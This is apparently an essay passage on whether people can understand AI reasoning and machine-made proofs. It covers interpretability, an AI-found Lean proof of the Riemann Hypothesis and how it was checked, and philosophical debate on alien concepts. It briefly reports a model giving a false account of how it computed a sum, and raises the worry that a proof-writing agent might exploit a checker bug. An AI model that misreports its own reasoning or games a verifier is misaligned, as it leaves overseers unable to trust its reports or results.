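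In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) sees no reason to expect people to keep up with machines. His example is recognising top quarks, unstable particles that physicists identify from the debris of their decay. Physicists used to look for signs they understood, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks trained on simulated collisions do significantly better. Researchers can extract a few meaningful measurements from such a network, but the network always does better than those measurements alone. Schwartz thinks the network's power lies in that extra accuracy, and he expects the gap between what people can interpret and what machines can do to grow.

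Schwartz also rejects Krenn and colleagues' view that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person. Schwartz argues that a Nobel laureate can explain physics to a child because they have practically the same kind of brain, but a mathematician who can't teach calculus to a cat still understands calculus. Schwartz compared the number of synapses in animal brains with the number of weights in language models, and predicted that the models would pass the human brain on this measure within a few years and continue to grow.

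But size is poor evidence of which concepts a mind can have. The extra accuracy with top quarks may come from thousands of small correlations that a physicist could follow individually but not combine. If so, the network has not necessarily understood anything deeper than people have. With the addition network, the human description worked better than the original. When Nanda and colleagues made most of the units keep only the parts that the trigonometric rules call for, the network's measured error fell by 77%. Addition has a short, exact rule, but recognising top quarks may not. Schwartz's argument is strongest for subjects without such rules, but in those subjects it is also least clear that there is anything to understand beyond the calculation.

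Even if Schwartz is right about what machines can do, people would lose something if they gave up trying to understand. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, points out that scientists who understand a theory can use it to find errors, form new hypotheses by analogy and connect one field with another. They can also tell when the theory is likely to fail. He fears that people who cannot do these things might need AI to explain theories as well as produce them.

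In *Beyond Human*, the media theorist Beatrice Fazi (2021) doubts that machines could fully explain to people how they reach their answers. Her example is a handwritten zero. A person sees something like an upright oval, while a network detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels in a grid of numbers and builds representations that no programmer would or could have chosen. Fazi calls the two kinds of abstraction incommensurable, meaning that there is no common standard for measuring one against the other. She argues that explaining an abstraction requires some shared experience, which people and computers do not have. She accepts that people will keep comparing their thinking with a machine's, but expects the comparison always to be partial.

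Shared experience seems too strict a requirement for understanding. People blind from birth can learn optics. The addition network has never had an experience, yet researchers described its method in human mathematics and showed that the description worked when they changed the network. That gave the researchers and the network a common standard, at least for this task. Fazi could answer that mathematicians already had the language for circles and angles, and that other networks may use representations people have no words for. Researchers who label a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" might also overlook parts of it that don't fit the label.

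### Asking the machine

It is much easier to get an explanation from a machine than to look inside it, but the explanation may not describe what the machine did. Creel discusses an early method called LIME, which computer scientists designed partly for doctors who distrusted diagnoses that came without reasons. LIME examines how the diagnostic system responds to cases similar to one patient's, without looking inside the system, and fits a simple formula to the results. The doctor gets a few understandable factors, such as symptoms that counted for or against flu. But the system may have weighed thousands of tiny factors, and LIME's formula only imitates its behaviour for similar patients, so it may be wrong for a very different patient.

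When a chatbot explains its reasoning, it generates more text, and nothing guarantees that this text matches the computation behind its first answer. When researchers turned up the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model confidently described its own towers and suspension cables and did not mention the interference. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

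That description correctly explained why 36 + 59 is 95, but it was a false account of how the model had reached the answer. People make the same kind of mistake about themselves, and in science it often does little harm. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, and would do so even if he had made up the daydream. In the same way, a chemist could test a machine's explanation of why a drug works by changing the molecule, even if that explanation had played no part in the network's choice.

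A mathematician with a machine's proof can be almost indifferent to how the machine found it, because each step has to follow from the earlier ones whatever produced them. But a patient who asks why a program refused her a hospital bed needs an explanation that accurately describes what the program did. A sensible medical reason is no use to her if the program actually relied on her postcode. Someone may have to examine the program's internal states to check the explanation.

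## What is known when a machine proves a theorem that nobody has read?

Mathematicians seldom need to look inside a machine to check its answer, because checking is often much easier than finding. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 among the numbers he believed to be prime, meaning that nothing divides them except 1 and themselves. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that Mersenne was wrong about this one, using a test that did not produce any factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903:

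2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

In a story mathematicians like to tell, Cole silently multiplied the two factors on a blackboard, and later said that finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays". Someone who tried primes in order would have to rule out more than ten million before reaching the smaller factor. Checking Cole's answer takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. A schoolchild could do it in an afternoon without knowing how Cole found the factors, and would then know as well as he did that the number is not prime.

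Checking a formal proof is easier than finding one. Someone searching for a proof has many possible next steps at every point, and most of them lead nowhere. Once every step of a proof is written in a logical language, a program can test whether each one follows from earlier steps by a fixed set of rules, without having to choose where to go next. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis since 1859. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one such program checked the machine's proof in three minutes and fifteen seconds.

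### Simon says

In 1976 a computer did part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. The two men showed that every map contains at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. The computer then showed, for each arrangement, that four colours are enough for any map containing it if they are enough for every smaller map. Nobody could check all of this by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. He imagined that mathematics on Mars developed much as it did on Earth until a genius named Simon appeared. Simon at first published ordinary proofs, but later he began to justify some steps by saying that the argument was too long to print and that he had verified it himself. Other Martians could reconstruct only some of his results,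 but his prestige was so great that they accepted them all, and "Simon says" became a recognised reason for believing a theorem.

Tymoczko thought that the Martians were no longer doing mathematics. He held that "by computer" is the same kind of appeal as "Simon says", except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. Since that evidence comes from physics and engineering, he concluded that the four-colour theorem rests partly on experience, like a result in the natural sciences. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that reading through a proof is how people find out whether it is correct, and is not part of what makes it a proof. On Teller's view, mathematicians who check a proof by machine are using a new method of checking without changing what they mean by a proof.

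In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole four-color theorem, including the part done by computer, and a proof assistant checked it. People could then trust a general checker, also used for other theorems, instead of programs written for that one problem.

Lean is now the most popular proof assistant. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in a programming language, and can build on Mathlib, a large library of standard mathematics that human experts have checked. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, so users do not have to trust whoever wrote it. This is why they could deal so quickly with a proof that no person had read.

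### Four checks

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis working with Claude. He published it on 20 November 2026, only as Lean code, in 175,187 files. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code humans have ever written. The code also proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions.

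The original Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers s, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at every negative even number. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part of s is ½ at all its other zeros. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that this means the distribution of the primes never strays too far from the expected pattern.

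The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. They followed four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that had appeared the week before, when mathematicians were already struggling to judge large amounts of AI-written Lean:

1. Is the statement correct? The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over its wording carefully.
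2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran all of it through Lean without errors, and they got the same raw list of logical steps.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement into a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matches the theorem Alpöge's code proves.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, went through the raw steps and accepted them.

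The third question matters because 17 million lines could easily hide a redefinition of a term such as "zeta function". The fourth became more pressing in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that Lean's developers used to rely on several checkers, since two programs by different authors are unlikely to share a bug. Then AI models became very good at finding bugs, and some people wondered whether an AI agent that had to produce a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unasked, but people did find a spate of real bugs. He therefore wrote con-leche, the checker that needed only three minutes. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

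Sutherland noted that older versions of con-leche and a similar checker returned no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the files, but passed them when he raised the limit. Neither problem was evidence of a mistake in the mathematics, and the newer version of con-leche accepted everything.

A person still has to read the theorem's statement, because no program can tell whether it means what mathematicians mean. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is two lines of code. It states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. The "+ 1" is needed because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

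Small details like these can go wrong. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean covers all natural numbers, including 0, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the error would be noticed. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof may then succeed. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result. One of those papers claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

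The Riemann Hypothesis was an easy case because its statement is short and the definitions behind it were already in Mathlib. The statement in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Even Alpöge's release contains statements that needed fresh reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* (2026) explains that Alpöge supplied his own wording for the related functions. In two places it says "greater than" where "greater than or equal to" would have included genuine zeros that are not on Riemann's line.

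Someone who has read the two lines and knows that the checks succeeded also knows that the Riemann Hypothesis is true. She has better evidence than Tymoczko's Martians, who had only Simon's reputation. The checks don't depend on Claude's reputation, so the proof would be just as good if it had come from a known liar. She does depend on programs and computer chips, so Tymoczko would say her knowledge rests partly on experience. But she has the kind of evidence that Durán and Formanek ask for, which comes from several reliable methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

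### How long is the proof?

The figure of 250,000 pages, which Torres reported and many others repeated, was a joke. Alpöge had amused himself by generating an enormous written version from the Lean code. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or smaller than ½. He mentioned the page count in his announcement, and people took it seriously. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge's admission a few days later that he finds a "big number extremely hilarious". It puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source. The reading time of nearly fourteen years has no basis either, because it came from the 250,000-page figure.

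The code gives a firmer measure. Reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take about 47,000 hours, or some 24 years of full-time work. The reader would have little help, because only one of the 175,000 files contained any comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article by a Chinese technology outlet (Jay, 2026).

Volunteers soon tried to trim the code. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, and that the rest builds what the argument needs, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. When they used automatic tools to delete everything the theorems did not depend on, they removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

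On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite of the proof, made with colleagues and Claude. The repository, *grh-lean*, posted under the name lsernau, describes it as a short proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original. It passed all of his checks the next day, including a five-hour run through six kernels. By Jay's account, an ordinary computer can compile it in an hour or two, whereas the original took a powerful one 21 hours.

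Reading the compact edition at ten seconds a line would take a little over five working weeks. If the volunteers' figure of 6.6% is right, the final argument alone originally took up more than a million lines, so Sernau's team must have shortened the argument as well as the preparations for it. Most of the original length therefore came from the way Claude and Alpöge first wrote the proof down, not from the difficulty of the theorem.

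The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one because it includes explanations and has a clearer structure. Reading it at the same pace would take about five months, but a mathematician would probably learn the argument faster from it than from the compact edition. Ten seconds per line is probably too short for the compact code, which packs more into each line. Someone who only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones is repeating work that a machine has already done better.

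The rewrite is also evidence about whether Claude understands the proof. Keeping the theorems while cutting more than 99% of the lines required working out which parts of the argument depend on which others, which is close to what understanding a proof means. A program that understands nothing can delete lines and check whether Lean still accepts the rest, but the volunteers' experience shows that this achieves little. Because Sernau and his colleagues took part, the rewrite is only weak evidence about what Claude could do alone.

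### What readers have worked out

Other mathematicians began drawing maps of the argument on the day of its release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

1. A certain weighted sum measures how far the primes depart from their average pattern. The proof shows that, over long stretches of numbers, such as from ten thousand to a million, this sum never rises much above the square root of the number reached.
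2. A zero of the zeta function with a real part greater than ½ would push the sum higher than that somewhere in those stretches, so there are no such zeros.
3. Riemann already knew that the zeros in question come in pairs, placed symmetrically on either side of ½. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left, and all of them must lie on the line itself.

Specialists understand the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which needs a new way to control the primes. Its main idea goes back to the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a simple method for a similar problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

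Stepanov's method relies on the fact, familiar from school algebra, that a polynomial of degree 100 can be zero at no more than 100 points. If it is zero ten times over at each point, as (x − 2)¹⁰ is at 2, it can be zero at no more than ten points. So to show that an equation has few solutions, a mathematician can look for a polynomial of fairly low degree that is zero many times over at every solution. Mathematicians identify a repeated zero by taking derivatives, which are zero there too. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so for decades nobody could use the method on the primes.

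*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they got round this. Alpöge had an idea that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the project towards a similar but harder one. Claude then proposed a long chain of "theta lifts", an established technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift stands in for one repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

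A reader who follows that much can answer a few what-if questions. For example, the method would give a much weaker limit without repeated zeros. Getting from there to the full estimate takes a great deal of specialised mathematics. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems within two days of the release. It explains how the Riemann Hypothesis follows from one main inequality, which in turn follows from thirteen further claims. The guide does not fully prove any of the thirteen, so readers have to find those proofs in the Lean code. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics around his own proof.

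One reason is the breadth of the argument. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared Lean proofs of five theorems, three of which people had proved without AI. The Riemann proof draws on the equivalent of 12 fields of mathematics, and 29% of the links between its steps join different fields, both the highest figures of the five. Few people know that many fields well enough to follow such an argument alone. The numbers are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and software sorted the steps into fields by the names of files and results, but they are consistent with what mathematicians had told him about AI proofs in general.

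Zador adds that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that a problem like this would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The second looks close to what happened, though in October Tao still thought it was beyond current AI.

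On 1 December, eleven days after the proof's release, the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre. Specialists could evidently explain some of the argument by then, but a lecture to a general mathematical audience is a poor measure of how much of the hard estimate anyone had mastered.

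Earlier, in October 2026, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that the zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from one edge of the region where they can occur. Quanta Magazine's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had already unpacked that proof, unlike other recent proofs by AI.

### What a proof is for

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object to calling Alpöge's code a proof in the full sense. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then build on those ideas. A proof also gave people a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle each of them could work through it alone. De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions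 and small mistakes, but people can understand these proofs well enough to discuss them and find the errors. On this view, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, so code that no one can follow does not qualify even if it is correct.

De Toffoli and Duede's point about relying on other people's word is the weaker part of their case. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the exported proof and run con-leche on it in a few minutes. They have to rely on the program, but not on the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Most mathematicians rely on referees and colleagues for long human proofs, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that researchers regularly trust results from outside their own fields.

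They are more convincing about insight. Yates writes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these are now theorems. That is a large gain, and it does not require anyone to understand the proof. But Yates also remembers that everyone believed the hypothesis and nobody could prove it. People already confident that it was true mainly wanted to know why, and they did not learn that from 17 million lines without comments.

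This does not justify changing the meaning of "proof". If a proof must be intelligible to people, the same code might not be a proof in November but become one the next year, after someone wrote a good textbook about it. De Toffoli and Duede could accept that, since intelligibility depends on the readers as well as the text. But mathematicians would then need another word for what happened on 21 November, when they gained the right to use the hypothesis as a theorem instead of an assumption. It is simpler to say that the theorem is proved but people do not yet understand why it is true.

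Many mathematicians hope that insight will follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas, and Alpöge has promised to understand the argument properly and write it up. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain at least what they did, including which steps required new ideas and which were already well known. Huiberts wrote it in October about OpenAI, which had spread 372 results over 719 documents with little care for attribution or exposition. A journal would tell a human author who submitted such work to revise it, and Huiberts sees no reason to treat a company differently. By that standard, part of the trouble with an unreadable proof is that its authors stopped too early, and that part has little to do with the limits of human minds.

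Mathematicians have had little incentive to explain someone else's proof, because they traditionally earn jobs and prizes by proving theorems first. Sanderson argues in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (2026) that proofs were always a stand-in for the real aim of advancing human understanding, and that they lose their value as a stand-in once machines can produce them without advancing it. Sanderson wants universities to reward a "motivated explanation", one that lets a reader see why anyone would think of taking each step, as they have rewarded the solution of an open problem. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) similarly calls for more credit for digesting proofs.

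If these reforms fail, a proof could stay unread for decades only because reading it is bad for a career. An outsider might then conclude that people couldn't understand it, even though nobody with the right training had seriously tried.

### Which barrier?

On the day the proof was released, its length alone kept anyone from following it. Five days later, length was mostly no longer a barrier. The Riemann Hypothesis has a proof that a person can read in five weeks, which is less time than many students spend on a single course, though there may be other theorems whose shortest proofs are too long for anyone to read.

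The remaining barrier is mainly training. The proof uses theta lifts and other advanced tools that some mathematicians know well, but almost nobody knows all of them. A group could divide the components among its members. The three-step summary partly addresses Lem's worry about such groups, because it shows what each part must establish for the next.

So far there is little sign that people lack a concept they would need to understand the proof. Every definition in the code is built up from ones that people wrote, so a reader can always find out what a term means. A concept could still be missing, because a reader can look up a definition and not see why anyone would want it. The chain of √X lifts may be one instance of a general idea that nobody has named. If so, mathematicians would have to work out that idea before they could explain the chain's length.

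Two weeks of reading cannot establish the claim in Landymore's title that human mathematicians "can't" understand the proof. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and experts needed months to find a serious gap in it, even though Wiles could answer their questions. The evidence for a limit on human understanding would be stronger if specialists had studied every component of the short version for years and still could not say which assumptions the main estimate needs or whether the method would work for a related problem.

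## Could a machine have concepts that people cannot acquire?

Every term in the Riemann proof has a definition that a reader can look up, but a neural network might learn to sort things in a way that no human word or definition matches. People might lack its concept only temporarily, as everyone lacked the concept of a gene in 1800, or they might never be able to acquire it. According to one influential argument, nobody could ever have good reason to believe that another mind's concepts were so different.

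### A language nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea that different cultures or scientific periods divide up the world with different systems of categories, so that one group's thoughts may have no counterpart in another's system. He called these systems conceptual schemes and compared them by comparing languages. Speakers of two languages share a scheme if each language can be translated into the other. Speakers with a wholly different scheme would have a language that nobody could translate into ours at all.

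Suppose explorers find creatures exchanging long strings of clicks that the explorers cannot translate. The clicks might express thoughts that humans cannot grasp, or they might not be speech. Davidson believed that any evidence for the first explanation is also evidence for the second. He thought this claim needed an argument, because without one it does little more than define a language as something people can translate.

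He pointed out that speech depends closely on belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright presents herself as believing it. An observer can see without translation that a creature wants food, but not that it has a view about honour. Observers who cannot translate the clicks therefore have no grounds for crediting the creatures with the detailed beliefs that would make the clicks speech. A go-between would not help. If a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, told us he was translating Plutonian, which we cannot, we would have to wonder whether we had translated his Saturnian correctly.

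A defender of alien schemes might answer that the creatures have one if what they say is largely true, even though we cannot translate it. Davidson replied that we have no idea of truth in a language apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this one for each of its sentences:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

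The second half translates the German sentence into English. For a sentence that nobody can translate, there is nothing to put there.

This shows only that English speakers could not state what would make the creatures' sentences true, not that the sentences could not be true. Nobody in 1800 could have stated what would make a sentence about genes true either. Davidson could reply that English later gained the word. But then his claim is about what English could become, and Tarski's requirement gives no reason to think that English could grow to include every concept any mind might have.

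Davidson found smaller failures of translation easier to accept. A language may have a word that matches nothing in another, and people can make sense of the gap because they can translate most of what surrounds it. Even then, he doubted that anyone could tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", he may have mistaken one kind of two-masted boat for another, or he may use the word differently. To begin, an interpreter has to assume that a speaker is right about most things, but she has no general rule for interpreting the odd sentences left over. Davidson concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. He did not conclude that all speakers share one scheme either, because he thought neither claim made sense.

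Language models speak human languages, unlike the clicking creatures, so the more realistic possibility is that a model shares most human concepts and has some that people lack. Davidson's argument is weaker against this possibility. His interpreter also has less evidence than an engineer does. The interpreter knows only which sentences a speaker accepts, whereas an engineer can change a network's internal states and observe the effects.

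### People who stay nine years old

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). According to *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009), Nagel considers people who permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds. They could never conceive some truths that other adults can. Beings might also exist who are as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above these people, and such beings might conceive things that we never could. Nagel thought it "crazily self-important" to suppose that human thought sets the limits of what exists.

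His example also suggests how people could have evidence of concepts they lacked. The permanent nine-year-olds would understand much of what other adults said, such as talk about supper and the weather. They would not understand talk about differential equations, but they could see that the people who talked that way could predict eclipses, so they would have good reason to think the baffling sentences meant something. Davidson's demand for evidence is much harder to meet when people understand nothing a speaker says.

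Edward objects that Nagel explains only why his own view is the natural one. Davidson knew he was departing from common sense, and he defended doing so by appealing to Tarski, which Nagel never discusses.

Edward also thinks that Nagel misread Davidson's commitments. In Edward's example, a chess player resigns because her opponent can force checkmate in four moves. A child who knows the rules asks why she gave up. The players explain and demonstrate on the board, but the child cannot follow, and tests show that he never will, except in simpler positions. He has all the concepts he needs, since the explanation mentions only kings, moves and other things he knows about. English can therefore express a truth that some English speakers cannot grasp. In the same way, superior beings might make statements that we could translate word for word but never understand. Davidson could accept that and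 still deny that any truth is untranslatable.

So even if Davidson was right, machines could understand more than people do by considering more of what everyone can express at once, as the players do compared with the child. They would need concepts that people lack only if they differed from people in the way Nagel's two groups of adults differ from each other.

### A category without a name

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, describe how a machine might arrive at such a concept. In their example, average lifespans are falling in a community and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity and traffic data. The system singles out one factor as crucial and identifies some places where it occurs: certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area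 of high pressure.

The factor might be a known parasite that thrives in certain weather, or an undetected disease, for which people would need only a new name. But it might also be a cause that cuts across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would not know what sort of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever count this last case as alien content. People would still know that the missing word was an adjective, because the system is sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't. They might learn to do the same from enough examples.

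In a second example, without that help, an AI system makes maps and is allowed to redesign its methods whenever it finds a better way to represent a place. It adopts projections that no person would find natural and geometries in which distances do not work as they do on paper. It stops separating where things are from when they happened or who governs them, and each symbol's meaning comes to depend on all the others. Eventually people might not be able to translate its maps into sentences, or even recognise them as maps.

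Even when a machine uses familiar words, their content might be alien. If a bank's system prints "Lucie is high risk", the words are English, but Cappelen and Dever argue that we need a theory of meaning to show that the system means by them what a bank manager would. Grindrod's theory, on which a word's meaning comes from an established human practice, would favour the ordinary reading, but it would not settle what the system's internal states represent.

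Davidson and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought about how an interpreter could translate a language from scratch by watching what its speakers say and when. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why this might fail with a machine:

- The interpreter may see that the machine is sorting things intelligently and find that no human category sorts them in the same way.
- The method may not get started, because it works by crediting the speaker with beliefs, desires or sensible actions, and a machine may have none.

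The second reason suited GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that did little but continue text. Systems that carry out long tasks are easier to interpret, because an interpreter can take Dennett's intentional stance towards them. The first reason does not depend on how capable the machine is. It is also a direct reply to Davidson, because the interpreter has evidence of intelligent sorting before she has any translation.

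But someone still has to show that the machine's states have content at all. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man who insists that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs and takes part in no conversations, he answers that rocks get their meaning differently, from the position of their quartz crystals. They compare this with asking whether creatures without money or jobs could have a recession. Because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity, a collapse in barter could count as one, but a widespread need for haircuts could not. Similarly, if content consists of conditions under which a statement would be true, whatever gives a state its content has to be able to explain why the state has those conditions and not others. The position of quartz crystals cannot explain this, but a feature of the data-mining system that responds to certain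 patients, birds and weather might.

### Near matches and borrowed words

If people cannot translate a machine's content, Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to deal with it. The first, which they call bridging, is to find human content that is close enough to be useful. People already do this with one another. Two friends probably never associate exactly the same things with a name, but they understand each other if their ideas are similar. A description of a painting captures only part of what the painting shows. Someone who cries "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, and a listener who treats the cry as the statement "I am in pain" has not translated it but knows what to do.

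To build such a bridge, people have to ask what the content is for. The listener can match "ouch" with a statement because she learns from both that someone needs help. People would first need to know what function the content serves in a machine, and that function may be unlike any that thoughts serve in people.

A near match could be useful and still mislead. Suppose health officials decide that the data-mining system's factor is roughly "air pollution". They might save lives by acting on this. They would also correctly answer what-if questions about cases where the factor and air pollution occur together. In other cases, such as the migratory birds, they would be wrong and might not notice.

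The other remedy is integration, in which people adopt the machine's concept as their own. The obvious way is to coin a word. Cappelen and Dever use "gloobish" and distinguish two things that people could mean by it:

- "Gloobish" could mean "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can introduce the word in this sense, but it gives people nothing they could not already say by pointing at the light.
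- "Gloobish" could mean the feature itself. People would then rely on the machine to fix the word's meaning, without the machine being part of that meaning. The content would have become content of a human language.

Only the second would count as integration, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people could achieve it. Ordinary speakers let experts fix the meaning of many words, but this may involve respecting the experts and believing that they know more about the subject. A machine may have no knowledge to respect, so people may not be able to defer to it in the same way.

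Even if it worked, it would not by itself give people any understanding. As a boy, Strevens could say that water has covalent bonds. By most theories he was talking about covalent bonds, because chemists had fixed what the term meant, but he could not say what depended on them. Someone who correctly says that the birds are gloobish may be in the same position, with no human expert to ask. She would begin to understand gloobishness if she could recognise a new case for herself and say what would happen to the community's lifespans if gloobishness disappeared.

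### Grue and stranger things

In *AI and Alien Languages*, the Swedish philosopher Matti Eklund separates three grades of strangeness in Cappelen and Dever's examples. The mildest involves predicates like "grue", which the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. If the time is the start of 2040, an emerald in a shop window today is grue, and so is a sapphire that stays buried until 2041. "Grue" seems to lump together two unrelated things. Other predicates might be so much odder that people could never learn to use them in practice, but their grammar would still be ordinary, just as "the stone is grue" has the same grammar as "the stone is green". The data-mining example belongs to this mildest grade.

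A stranger language would build its sentences from unfamiliar parts. A simple English sentence usually has a name, which picks something out, and a predicate, which describes it. Eklund discusses a language devised by the philosopher Agustín Rayo whose symbols are all of one kind. A string of them corresponds to a set of possible worlds, or ways things might have been, so it has conditions under which it is true. No symbol names or describes anything, but together the symbols narrow down the possibilities, roughly as a pair of coordinates narrows down a place on a map.

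The strangest case would be a language with no sentences that could be true or false. Eklund has in mind expressions that describe the world, as statements do, but have no conditions under which they are true. Familiar expressions such as "Ouch" are also neither true nor false, but they don't describe the world. The nearest equivalents to statements in such a language might be rules for updating something, or limits on how probable various things are.

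He uses "alien" for languages that differ from familiar ones in structure, so he applies it only to the last two grades. A language with the word "grue" has an unusual vocabulary but an ordinary structure. Cappelen and Dever use "alien" more broadly, for any content that people cannot express.

A sentence's appearance is a poor guide to its structure. For example, a language might contain the sentence "Socrates Plato", made only of two names. If its speakers put two names together to mean that both belong to the same person, the sentence only looks alien, since English can say the same thing in a few more words. Conversely, if a language model processes language very differently from people, its sentences might look like English but have a different underlying structure. Eklund offers this as speculation and sees many problems with it. A system that learns without any special faculty for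 language could still learn English with its usual structure. He finds it more plausible that a language machines developed for themselves would be structured differently.

Eklund believes that alien languages are possible. He asks why there should not be such languages, and finds the arguments against them inadequate. He does not rely on examples like Rayo's, because a critic can always deny that the symbols represent anything or find a familiar structure behind them. In a later book, Davidson claimed that nobody could understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, the joining of a predicate to its subject. Eklund replies that Davidson considered only the languages people already know.

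This puts the burden of proof on those who think alien languages impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one in any particular machine. Eklund's grades also do not measure how hard a language would be for people to learn. He can explain the idea behind Rayo's language in a paragraph, whereas a grue-like predicate with ten thousand clauses would be ordinary in structure but too long for anyone to keep in mind. A neural network may well use predicates like that, since its weights can combine thousands of small factors. So people may be most likely to fail with concepts that are ordinary in structure but too long to keep in mind, a grade that Eklund leaves out.

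### More distinctions than descriptions

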